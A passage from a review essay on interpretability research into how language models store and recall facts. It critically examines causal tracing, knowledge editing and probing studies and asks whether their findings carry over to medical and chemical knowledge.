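These are hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues caution that the results tend to fall in a similar region of the model. Some of the movement may also come from the method. *But is it really in Rome?*, an investigation of ROME posted on the forum LessWrong, points out that restoring ten layers at once cannot identify a single layer, and that the effect is less concentrated when the model is unsure of the next word. The examples are compatible with the claim that the early and middle layers matter for recall, but they count against the more precise claim that a fact has one layer of its own.

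A prompt's wording can also supply part of the answer. On the first two Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the top ten candidates at layers 3 and 2, long before the traced layer. Benz and colleagues attribute this to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because the effect disappeared when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. A case history contains many more words that could act as cues like this.

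Models that generate text from left to right process the subject before the rest of the question. In LLaDA-8B, by contrast, every position can attend to every other. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that its first attention layer brings the wording of the relation to the subject's position, and its early MLP layers use the combination to look up the fact. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation's words in that attention layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained.

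This model therefore produces different keys for different wordings of a question, and an edit fitted to one wording transfers poorly to others. Guo and colleagues improved transfer by fitting each edit to many partly hidden versions of the statement, in both directions. Accuracy on reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject, rose from 22.4% to 63.2%. So the first step in the standard account, in which the model enriches the subject regardless of the question, depends partly on the order in which a model reads.

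### Changing the task

A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can use that fact to complete a sentence, answer a question or reject a false statement. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, asked whether language models can do the same. They used five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, a landmark's country, the city of a company's headquarters and a musician's instrument. They presented 46 facts for each relation, 230 in total, in six formats with ten wordings each.

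They followed these facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, most of them from its initial training. If the model keeps each fact in one shared place, then a fact that it can retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format that it has learned to handle:

step(fact, format) ≤ max(step(fact, any other format), step(format))

The first term is the earliest version of the model that reliably retrieves the fact in that format. Retrieval is reliable if the probability of the right answer, rescaled so that chance is 0 and certainty is 1, averages more than 0.6 over the ten wordings. The last term is the earliest version that reliably retrieves at least a quarter of all the facts in that format. Suppose the model can complete the sentence about Paris from version 20 and can generally handle multiple choice from version 30. It should then be able to choose Paris from a list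 by version 30. The prediction fails if the model can't do so until version 45.

| Format | Example | Facts available by the predicted version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence completion | The capital city of France is | 31.9% |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital? | 41.9% |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | 47.4% |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | 49.7% |
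| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | 65.3% |
| Multiple choice | The open question with four options | 72.3% |

The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 pairs of fact and format that could test it. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the failure rate was 50.3%. Looser and stricter definitions of reliable retrieval gave failure rates between 33.5% and 50.9%.

A simpler possible explanation for these failures is that some formats are harder than others. A model that has half-learned a fact may be able to pick Paris out of four cities but not produce the name unaided. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts that the model first learned to recognize, as in multiple choice, carried over to formats other than true-or-false only 3% to 42% of the time, compared with 40% to 90% for facts it first learned to produce.

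A second test helps to separate the two explanations. If facts differ only in how well the model knows them, and formats only in how hard they are, the results should roughly follow a sum:

log P(right answer) = average + effect of the fact + effect of the format

Elhelo and colleagues rejected this additive model at every stage of training. In the final 7B model, particular combinations of fact and format explained 23% of the variance beyond what the sum predicts. Difficulty is therefore probably not the whole explanation, although a single shared store would not have to follow this formula.

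### Separate components for separate formats

Elhelo and colleagues then looked inside four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters for components that serve one fact in one format. They dropped sentence completion and, for some relations, added two-step questions, such as the capital of the country that contains a given landmark. For each fact and format they trained a mask, which is a set of on/off switches covering every attention head and every neuron in the MLP layers. The training favored small sets of components that passed three tests:

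- **Necessity:** switching the components off reduces the probability of the right answer to chance.
- **Sufficiency:** when meaningless letters replace "France" in the prompt, copying in the components' saved activations brings the answer back.
- **Specificity:** neither intervention affects other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.

The search minimized the total of these terms:

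loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × (share of heads selected + share of neurons selected)

It found such components for all five relations. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, switching off the selected components lowered accuracy on the target fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and by at most 8% elsewhere. Copying in their activations restored 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing. In the 27B model, accuracy fell by 10% to 93% on the target and by at most 2% elsewhere. Recognition formats were harder to isolate than production formats, with scores of 0.21 and 0.11 respectively on a scale where 0 means complete separation.

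With so many neurons to choose from, a search that rewards separation might find separate components even if the model stored each fact only once. Elhelo and colleagues tested the masks on wordings and facts that the search had not used, which makes it unlikely that the masks merely fit particular sentences. When they repeated the search without requiring the sets for different formats to be disjoint, the overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) was still only 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.05 share about a tenth of their neurons.

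They also considered whether the model might store each fact once and use separate components to read it out in each format. If so, disabling the components for one format should impair recall of every fact in that format, and disabling a stored fact should impair its recall in every format, but neither happened.

Even with these checks, the separation is partly a result of training, which penalized any effect on other formats. A useful further control would be to run the same search on two groups of wordings within a single format. If it found equally separate components there, the separation would reflect the model's redundancy and the power of the search, and would have little to do with format. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many separate sets of components exist within one format. Random locations succeeded in Wang and Veitch's example, which is a reason to take this possibility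 seriously.

The experiment shows that an intervention can disable a fact in one format and leave it available in another. A developer who tests whether knowledge is gone by asking only one kind of question may therefore miss knowledge that remains. The experiment is weaker evidence that the model keeps a separate copy of the fact for each format.

Such partial removal is less effective when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components for one format and compared the model's direct answers with its answers after step-by-step reasoning. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, direct accuracy fell by 20% to 72%, but accuracy after reasoning fell by 12% to 30%. When they instead switched off the components for the other format whose removal did the most harm, direct accuracy fell by at most 8% and accuracy after reasoning fell by 11% to 31%.

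They conclude that reasoning draws on the components for several formats. The second comparison may exaggerate this, since reasoning takes up to 200 tokens and a disruption at any of them could spoil the final answer. The extra tokens can't explain the first comparison, where accuracy fell less, because they would make it fall further. Before the intervention, the model answered questions about all of these facts well in every format, so the results may not apply to knowledge that a model has only partly learned.

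### Changing the subject

Ortu and colleagues (2024) studied what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. After "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". In GPT-2 small, two attention heads seemed to determine which answer the model gave in most cases. These heads lower the score of the word they attend to, so multiplying their attention to the false answer by five made the model copy it less often and raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

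*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main result but found problems with the data. The original study was meant to include only facts that GPT-2 small knew, but even without the false statement, the model's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. More than half of the prompts were about vehicles or computers. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads, true answers outnumbered false ones in those two categories and in internet and telecoms, but the model still usually gave the false answer in every other category.

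Nearly all the vehicle and computer prompts were about which company makes a product, and the product's name usually includes the company, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The model could get these right by copying from the product's name, so this result may not mean that the mechanism depends on the subject.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested this by separating prompts whose subject contained the answer, which made up 62.3% of the GPT-2 data, from the rest. When they multiplied the attention of the two heads by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. The gap was much smaller in the larger Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that this model relied more on recall. Much of GPT-2's apparent recall was therefore probably copying, so comparing subject areas can mislead if prompts contain the answer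 more often in one area than in another.

Campregher and colleagues also replaced the false statement in each prompt with a true one. When they then multiplied the heads' attention by ten, the share of true answers fell below 70% in both models. This would not be expected if the heads suppressed only false information, so they seem to suppress copying whether or not the copied statement is true. In the prompts with false statements, strengthening randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 mostly left the model repeating the false answers, so the original effect is specific to these heads.

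The format of the prompt mattered about as much as the attention heads. When Dotsinski and colleagues followed the false statement with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2 small chose the true answer over the false one in 49.8% of cases, without any change to its attention. When the prompt repeated the sentence instead, the model chose the true answer in 5.0% of cases, though the set of prompts was somewhat different.

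There is also some evidence that heads do specialize by subject. In Pythia-6.9B, Campregher and colleagues found heads that mattered a great deal for one category of answer and hardly at all for others. One head favored the false answer when the answer was a location and the true answer when it was a language. Its effects nearly canceled out over the whole dataset, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have dismissed it. Similarly, a study of general facts could miss a head that matters for chemistry or medicine. The dataset mostly covers locations, languages, organizations and people, and Campregher and colleagues suggest building new datasets for science and engineering.

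In GPT-2, the strength of the main attention heads' effects varied between categories, but the direction stayed the same. Campregher and colleagues suspect that specialization increases with model size, though they compared only two models, from different families.

### Changing the model

Other models do not simply continue that trend. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B, Dotsinski and colleagues found just one head that clearly favored copying. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favored the true answer, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may spread this work over more heads, or the method may have missed the heads that do it. The method reads intermediate states as if they were final, but about half of Llama's final score appeared only in the last layer.

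*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts. In most of the GPT and Llama models, causal tracing gave the familiar result that early MLP layers matter most at the last subject token. In the Qwen models, restoring the output of early attention layers also had a strong effect. The DeepSeek models in the study were built on Qwen or Llama models and generally behaved like their base models.

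Two further tests gave conflicting results on how much early attention matters in Qwen. In the first, Choe and colleagues used Meng and colleagues' method of holding either the attention or the MLP output at its corrupted value, at the layers where each kind of effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fixing the MLP output this way removed 83.55% of the effect, while fixing the attention output removed only 8.25%. The figures for Llama-3.2-1B were 89.40% and 10.82%.

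For the other test, Choe and colleagues adapted Geva and colleagues' count of subject-related tokens and switched off attention or MLP updates at the subject in five consecutive layers. This time, blocking early attention in Qwen caused a large drop in the count. Choe and colleagues trust this test more because information can travel around a single blocked attention layer, and they conclude that Qwen stores facts mainly in early attention. A more cautious reading is that Qwen needs both early attention and its MLP layers, since holding back the MLP output did so much damage in every model family.

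Early attention might matter only because it gathers the parts of a name, as it did for athletes' names in Pythia. To check this, Choe and colleagues repeated the tracing with single-token subjects, and Qwen still differed from the GPT and Llama models. MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size did not explain the difference either. A model's family also doesn't fully predict whether it relies on early attention. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention when the researchers blocked it, and early attention made a significant contribution in GPT-2 Large.

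To attribute a difference between capitals and diagnoses to medicine, a researcher would therefore have to trace both in the same model.

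## Do the findings hold for medical knowledge?

Researchers have applied most of the tools described so far to medical knowledge, from the names of drug classes to whole hospital notes. The tools nearly always give readable results. It is much less clear whether models store and retrieve medical knowledge the same way they do simple facts such as the capital of France, because few researchers have tested the same model on both kinds of question in the same format.

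### Drug classes

The closest medical counterpart to "The Space Needle is in" is a question about which drugs belong to a class. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to such questions in two models with 8 billion parameters: the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenBioLLM-8B, a Llama model further trained on biomedical text. Because a class has many members and drug names split into tokens in different ways, the researchers offered two options and compared the model's scores for the letters A and B. The two models chose correctly 90% and 92% of the time.

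In one clean prompt, the question is whether ergotamine or araldite is a vasoconstrictor agent (a drug that narrows blood vessels). The corrupted prompt has "bronchoconstrictor agents" (which narrow the airways) instead, so the correct answer changes from ergotamine to araldite.

Patching the residual stream at the tokens of the class name had an effect in the first ten of the 32 layers. Khwaja and colleagues then patched MLP outputs about ten layers at a time, because patching a single layer did very little. The average maximum score was 0.76 at the class name and 0.80 at the last token of the prompt. Early MLP layers therefore seem to matter for drug classes, as they do for landmarks and athletes. But the effects were strongest at tokens in the middle of the class name, whereas Meng and colleagues found the strongest effects at the last token of the subject. Khwaja and colleagues suggest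 that drug classes and general facts may depend on different circuits.

The wording of the prompts could explain this difference more simply. Both class names in the example end in "agents". Before the first layer, the state at "agents" is identical in the two runs, so copying it changes nothing and the score is 0. Copying the states at the tokens that differ turns the corrupted prompt back into the clean one, so the score is 1, whatever the model has learned about drugs. In the next few layers, the patch still largely restores the input. Meng and colleagues added noise to every token of the subject, including the last, so their method did not have this bias toward the middle of a name.

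The MLP result is not guaranteed in the same way, because the corrupted token's own vector stays in the residual stream, but the result still favors tokens that differ between the prompts. A fairer test would use class names with different endings. Another test would put landmarks into the same two-choice format and check whether the strongest effect also moves to the middle of their names.

Khwaja and colleagues also trained linear probes to distinguish adrenergic alpha-agonists from alpha-antagonists, and central nervous system stimulants from depressants. The two classes in each pair have opposite effects. A probe on the summed activations of the class name's tokens was right every time, even before the first layer, where probes on single tokens were right only 52% to 64% of the time. The researchers concluded that the meaning of a drug class is spread across the tokens of its name and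 is already present in the model's initial token vectors.

Before the first layer, however, a token's vector does not depend on the surrounding text. The probe therefore receives the same sum for all 300 prompts about stimulants and another single sum for all 300 about depressants. A classifier can separate any two distinct points, so this probe would be just as accurate with two invented words.

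The single-token scores have a similar explanation. "Central nervous system stimulants" and "central nervous system depressants" share three of their four words. If each word were one token, a probe could do no better than chance on the shared words but could always be right on the fourth, so its expected accuracy would be (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 62.5%. The measured accuracy for this pair was 63% to 64%. To show that the vectors carry pharmacological meaning, a probe would have to learn the difference between agonists and antagonists from some drug classes and then recognize it in others.

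### Maps of medical knowledge

Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that handle patients' ages, symptoms, diseases, drugs and doses. They studied five models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, using four methods:

- They checked whether activations for related items, such as diseases from one medical specialty, cluster together at each layer.
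- They calculated how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in each layer's weights.
- They skipped one layer at a time and had another model, GPT-4o, grade the damage to the answer from 1 to 10.
- They patched activations between matched prompts. In one pair, a 75-year-old has memory problems, probably because of dementia, and a 5-year-old has the same problems, probably because of epilepsy.

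In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, the resulting map places age in layers 0–5, symptoms in layers 0–9 and 15–40, and drugs in layers 15–45. Diseases appear in layers 0–5 or possibly 27–37. For doses, the methods gave inconsistent results, except that they pointed to the first half of the model. Marinescu and colleagues conclude that Llama processes most medical knowledge in its first half. In GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen-32B, most of the analyses pointed to the second half instead.

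These intervals are weaker evidence of location than they seem. For three of the methods, Marinescu and colleagues smoothed the scores across neighboring layers and kept runs of at least two layers that scored above the 75th percentile. About a quarter of the layers, or 20 in Llama, will always score above the 75th percentile. Smoothing also makes neighboring layers score alike, so even random scores would usually produce a few such runs. A better test would compare each layer's score with the score the same method gives for shuffled labels or for questions about capitals.

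For clustering, the interval on the map is where the score rises fastest, which can be far from where the clusters are clearest. Marinescu and colleagues measured clustering with the silhouette score:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is an item's average distance from the rest of its own group, and *b* is its average distance from the nearest other group. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 5, the score is 0.2. The highest average scores in Llama were 0.19 for symptoms, at layer 63, and 0.16 for diseases, at layer 58. These scores indicate weak clusters. Both peaks are in the second half of the model, although its medical knowledge is supposedly in the first half.

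The four methods also used different prompts. For age, the sensitivity test asked when a person legally becomes an adult, and the skipping test asked how long people live around the world. Neither is much like the patching prompt about dementia and epilepsy. A disagreement between two methods could therefore come from the methods or the prompts, and agreement is just as hard to interpret.

Some of the patching scores may be unreliable. A full recovery scores 1, but the best layer for doses in Qwen averaged 7.33, with a spread of 12.29. Scores this large usually mean that the clean and corrupted runs gave nearly the same result on some prompts, and dividing by that small difference inflated the score. The model may have barely distinguished the two doses even before patching.

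Marinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth to check their maps against, but they suggest using the maps to choose which layers to fine-tune or to target for unlearning. Hase and colleagues' results for simple facts are a reason to test the edits directly first. It is also risky to attribute any layer range to medicine, because Llama and Qwen differ from each other at least as much as medical knowledge has been shown to differ from other knowledge.

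### Hospital notes

A hospital note has no single subject and may describe weeks of tests and treatment. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) studied how eleven models from the Qwen and Gemma families represent diagnoses, using 8,617 discharge summaries from the MIMIC-IV database. Professional coders had assigned each summary a main diagnosis from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases, and the researchers grouped these diagnoses into 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory disease and mental disorders.

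For each note, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens and used an SAE to break the average into features. A single feature was often enough to recognize a chapter. At the best layer, the best features had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. A linear probe using the full activations scored 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

The chapters were almost as easy to read in the earliest layers as in later ones, whereas in the athlete study the sport became more readable from layer to layer as the model looked it up. This is probably because Vaidyanathan and colleagues left the discharge diagnosis section in the notes, so the text states the diagnosis, while a name like "Tim Duncan" doesn't contain the word "basketball". Even without that section, the names of drugs, tests and procedures would strongly indicate the chapter, and the average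 over a note's tokens reflects all of these words before the model has done any medical reasoning.

The researchers checked whether the features respond only to disease names. They took the ten best features for each chapter and counted how many were active on other kinds of text. In the Qwen models, an average of 2.0 to 2.7 were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", and 0.3 to 0.6 on notes from the neighboring chapter. Almost none were active on sentences about geography, sports or food. A disease name alone therefore doesn't activate most of the features, but they could still be responding to the general vocabulary of a heart patient's note, for example. A classifier that only counted words would show how much of the result depends on vocabulary.

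Some of the signal did carry over to a different style of writing. Without refitting anything, Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the chapter directions to text from a collection of patients' questions. They measured how much of the advantage over chance remained:

retention = (AUC on new text − 0.5) / (best AUC on original text − 0.5)

For Qwen3.5-27B, this was (0.815 − 0.5) / (0.868 − 0.5), or 86%. Retention in the other Qwen models ranged from 45% to 76%.

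To test whether the models use this information, the researchers asked them to choose a note's chapter from 17 lettered options, and steered them by adding the direction for the correct chapter to the residual stream at the last token. They chose the best layer and steering strength on half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models, but by less than 2 points in the Gemma models.

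Four controls make the Qwen result more convincing. The researchers compared the chapter directions with directions for the wrong chapter, random directions of the same size, and directions built from notes with shuffled labels. They also added the direction that most directly raises the correct letter's score, to check whether the chapter direction was really the same direction. In Qwen3-8B-Base the two were almost perpendicular, and adding the letter's direction did not reproduce the effect.

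The Gemma results are much weaker. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtracted the effect of random directions, the remaining effect was about zero in Gemma-3-27B-it and MedGemma-4B-it. In the pretrained Gemma-3-27B, the chapter direction raised the probability by only 0.15 points, while random directions lowered it by 3.2 points. They report the difference as a chapter-specific effect of 3.3 points, but nearly all of it comes from the drop under random directions. They suggest that the MedGemma-4B result may reflect its SAE, which they took from its parent model.

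Steering also showed that the most readable layer is not the best place to intervene. In the Qwen models, steering worked best about 60% to 85% of the way through the layers, although the chapters were readable at almost every layer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, varying the steering strength changed the probability of the correct letter by up to 28 points at some layers but by only 2 points at others where the chapter was about equally readable. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch for simple facts, and this is one of the clearer cases of a finding that also holds in medicine.

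II-Medical-8B, which has extra medical training, gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, about the same as guessing. But its activations separated the chapters very well, and steering more than doubled the probability it assigned to the correct letter, to 13.5%. An auditor who tested only the model's answers would have missed this information.

The models' baseline scores on the classification task are hard to interpret because the printed prompt pairs eleven of the 17 chapter names with the code range for the following chapter. For example, "Diseases of the Circulatory System" has the codes for respiratory disease. The prompt also has no chapter for injuries. Every steering condition used the same prompt, so the comparisons between directions are less affected. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also steered three models while the models wrote a diagnosis in their own words.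 This added only 1.1 to 2.3 correct chapters per hundred notes, which suggests that the directions carry usable information but have little control over a longer answer.

### Medical jargon and medical training

If medical training changed where a model stores knowledge, findings from general-purpose models would be a poor guide to specialist ones. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of it trained further on medical text. They gave both models two tasks based on sentences from health records. In one, the model chose the definition of a term such as "hydromyelia" from five options. In the other, it decided whether a term was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

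The medical model did slightly worse than the general model on definitions (74.1% vs. 76.1%) and clearly worse at identifying jargon (53.1% vs. 58.8%). Of the 368 terms that the general model classified correctly and the medical model did not, 367 were ordinary terms that the medical model called jargon.

Keng and Sun then split each model's output into the direct contributions of its attention heads and MLP layers:

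score for an answer = sum of (weight × component's direct contribution to that answer)

The components' weights, normally all 1, make it possible to measure how often each component would be right on its own. On the definition task, the same four components, three attention heads and one MLP layer, ranked highest in both models. The full rankings were also similar, with a correlation of 0.72 on a measure that emphasizes the top of the list, compared with 0.59 on jargon identification. Removing the 20 best components reduced both models to guessing on the definition task, but on jargon identification, removing the best components did hardly more damage than removing random ones.

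Keng and Sun conclude that medical training changed how strongly the model relies on existing components, without moving its knowledge elsewhere. They support this by showing that the medical model's score on identification rose from 53.1% to 56.1% when they learned new weights for its components and changed nothing else. But their method measures only what a component adds directly to the score for an answer letter, so it would miss any enrichment of a term by early MLP layers. It is therefore expected that the best components for definitions were in layers 17 to 31 of a model whose layers are numbered 0 to 31. Medical training could also have changed that early enrichment without Keng and Sun detecting it.

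They also tested whether the components that help recognize medical jargon also help recognize materials science terms. Nine components ranked in the top 50 for both fields but not for a set of ordinary yes-or-no reading questions. The model has about 1,050 components, so two unrelated top-50 lists would share only two or three by chance. The overlap looks real, but its practical value is limited. One attention head, used alone, identified materials science terms with 76.9% accuracy, slightly better than the full model, but its accuracy on medical terms was only 56.2%, where guessing gives 50%. None of the nine exceeded 60% on the medical task. These components may respond to signs that a word is technical, such as rarity or a Latin ending, which would carry over between fields even if knowledge of what the words mean did not.

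### A capital and a diagnosis under one method

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, followed a model through the steps of one diagnosis, which none of the studies above did. They used the same method on a question about geography. They trained a substitute for the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, made up of features that people can usually interpret. For a given prompt, they traced which features contributed to which others and to the answer, then checked parts of the trace by suppressing or replacing features in the original model.

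The geography prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also contribute to "Austin" directly. Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer.

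The medical prompt describes a woman 30 weeks into pregnancy with pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. It asks which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but the trace shows that features for the pregnancy and the individual findings activated preeclampsia features, which promoted other symptoms of the condition. Suppressing the preeclampsia features made the model less likely to suggest those symptoms.

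In both cases, the model inferred something the prompt does not state and used it to reach the answer. "Dallas" is enough to identify Texas, but high blood pressure or a headache alone would not identify preeclampsia. The model has to combine several clinical findings, so the diagnosis fits poorly with an account in which the model looks up everything at the last token of one subject.

These are two hand-picked prompts in one model, and the substitute network only approximates the original. The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain how the model selected which findings to combine. The comparison is still valuable because, unlike the other medical studies, it holds the model and the method constant.

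### Editing medical knowledge

Editing gives the most discouraging results. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, built a benchmark called MedEditBench from two sets of medical exam questions. They kept only questions that a model got wrong and edited the model to give the right answer, one question at a time. They then measured three things:

- **Efficacy:** does the model now answer the question correctly?
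- **Generalization:** can it use the new fact in a clinical scenario that it previously got wrong?
- **Retention:** does it still answer other questions that it previously got right?

Most methods had an efficacy below 50%, whereas earlier work had reported over 90% on general benchmarks. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on one of the exams, with only the right answer as the target of each edit. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. GRACE stores edits in a separate lookup table, and AlphaEdit is a later method related to ROME and MEMIT that is designed to better protect existing knowledge.

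| Method | Efficacy (%) | Generalization (%) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 44.0 | 36.0 | 77.0 |
| ROME | 50.0 | 19.3 | 56.0 |
| MEMIT | 47.0 | 30.0 | 57.0 |
| GRACE | 23.0 | 32.0 | 69.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 51.0 | 42.0 | 64.0 |

Several features of the benchmark may exaggerate the gap between medicine and general facts. Choosing questions that the model gets wrong selects for facts it never learned or learned incorrectly, whereas researchers who edit simple facts often start with ones the model recalls well. Exam questions are also much longer, averaging about 50 tokens, compared with 12 in zsRE. ROME takes its key from the last token of the subject, and it is not obvious what the subject of a long exam question is.

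Chen and colleagues also scored edits more strictly than Meng and colleagues, who counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. Chen and colleagues had the edited model write an explanation and then choose an option. When they asked for the answer alone, ROME's efficacy in Llama-3.1-8B rose from 32.7% to 52.8%, and AlphaEdit's rose from 43.9% to 62.3%. In one case, they used MEMIT to teach the model that an answer was "gold", but the model kept returning to its earlier answer, "amalgam", in its explanation. This is consistent with Elhelo and colleagues' finding that written reasoning can draw on knowledge an intervention has not reached. LoRA did better when the model explained itself first, so explanations do not always weaken an edit.

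The GRACE scores also suggest a problem with the baseline, since a model may score above zero without being edited. Chen and colleagues also ran each method with longer explanations as the target of the edit, and in Qwen all three GRACE scores stayed exactly the same whatever the target was. They suspect that GRACE applies an edit only when a question is very close to a stored one. If its edits never took effect, the GRACE scores are those of an unedited model. That model would get 23% of the questions right even though the researchers had selected questions it got wrong, and would "forget" 31% of those it had previously got right. Some of this is to be expected, because the researchers shuffle the answer options for the edited questions, and a model that is guessing among four options will be right about a quarter of the time.

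From that baseline, ROME's edits raised efficacy by 27 points rather than 50 and lowered retention by 13 rather than 44. They also worsened performance on the clinical scenarios, and only AlphaEdit improved it by as much as 10 points. So the benchmark probably overstates how much existing knowledge the edits destroy, but its results still give good reason to doubt that a model can apply an edited medical fact to a patient.

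In *Editing Factual Knowledge and Explanatory Ability of Medical Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) edited medical facts in the simple format. For the triple (primaquine, side effect, nausea), for example, an edit replaces "nausea" with a false answer such as "stinging". In the medical model ChatDoctor-7B, ROME scored 72.7% and MEMIT scored 82.2%, and both did almost as well when the question was reworded. These scores are the share of answer tokens that the model predicted correctly, so they are not directly comparable with those from the exams or from CounterFact. They do show that medical content alone does not make locate-then-edit methods fail. The form of the knowledge and the way researchers test it probably account for much of the poor performance on exam questions.

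Xu and colleagues also found damage that CounterFact's neighborhood prompts would miss, because those prompts are about other subjects. After a ROME edit, ChatDoctor gave its original answers to only 61% of questions on other facts about the same drug or disease, compared with 87% to 92% for the other kinds of unrelated medical facts they tested. One would expect this from a method that uses the subject as its key. This damage matters more in medicine than in trivia, because a doctor needs to get many properties of a drug right together.

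Chen and colleagues also tried editing four blocks of five layers in Llama-3.1-8B and got the best results in layers 4–8 of 32. They infer that models store medical knowledge in shallower layers than the middle layers that Meng and colleagues identified for general facts. This does not follow, because Hase and colleagues found a mismatch between tracing and editing. There is also little contrast to explain, since ROME's default layer for simple facts in GPT-J is at about the same relative depth (layer 5 of 28, counting from 0).

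Changing the target of the edit made more difference. When Chen and colleagues had the model write an explanation of the right answer from a reference text and used the explanation as the target, ROME's efficacy in Llama rose from 32.7% to 52.8%, and its generalization from 29.6% to 44.7%. An edit that includes some of the reasons for a medical answer appears to work better than one that supplies only the answer.

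After 50 successive edits with MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on a test of school mathematics and produced strings of punctuation, while AlphaEdit left its score almost unchanged. Other researchers have seen the same collapse after editing general facts, so this weakness of the method also appears in medicine but is not specific to it.

### Which findings transfer?

The tools give readable results on medical knowledge. Probes and SAE features can identify the broad type of disease in a hospital note, and in the Qwen models, adding the corresponding direction changes the answer. But readable results are easier to get here than with simple facts, because medical text is full of words that give away the topic. An auditor could use these tools to detect that a model is processing cardiology, but would need further evidence that it can diagnose heart disease.

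Researchers don't yet know whether the same layers and token positions matter for medical knowledge as for simple facts. Early MLP layers contribute to answering questions about drug classes, which fits the account of simple facts, and the reported differences in position and depth all have plausible explanations unrelated to medicine. Researchers could settle the question with a fairly simple experiment, asking the same model about drug classes and landmarks in the same format and patching both in the same way.

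There is some evidence that models use similar steps for medical and general facts, though it comes mainly from Anthropic's two examples. In both fields, an unstated intermediate idea, such as Texas or preeclampsia, can lead to the answer. The part of the standard account that depends on a single well-known subject probably applies to a drug's side effects, but it is unlikely to be enough for a patient's diagnosis, where the model has to combine several findings.

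Edits transfer reasonably well to short medical facts and poorly to exam questions and clinical scenarios. None of these experiments tested deletion, and failing to insert a fact is not evidence that removing one would also fail. The experiments still suggest that developers should test any removal on new cases that depend on the knowledge, because a change that works on the original question may have little effect on how the model handles a patient's case.

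## Do the findings hold for chemistry?

Interpretability research on chemistry covers two kinds of model. Chemical language models are trained only on molecules written as strings of characters, while general language models learn chemical facts, such as the melting point of iron, from text. Researchers have found parts of chemical language models that respond to rings, bonds and groups of atoms, but these findings reveal little about how a general model recalls a fact. Work on general models is scarcer, and none of the studies below traces how a model gets from the subject of a chemical fact to the answer, the way Meng and colleagues did for landmarks.

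### Molecules as strings

Most chemical language models read SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as one line of text. Ethanol is CCO, for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row. SMILES usually leaves out hydrogen atoms because their number follows from how many bonds each atom normally forms. Parentheses enclose a branch, as in CC(C)O for isopropanol, and a pair of matching digits closes a ring, as in C1CCCCC1 for cyclohexane. The string can start from any atom, so OCC is also ethanol. Chemistry software chooses one standard version, called the canonical string.

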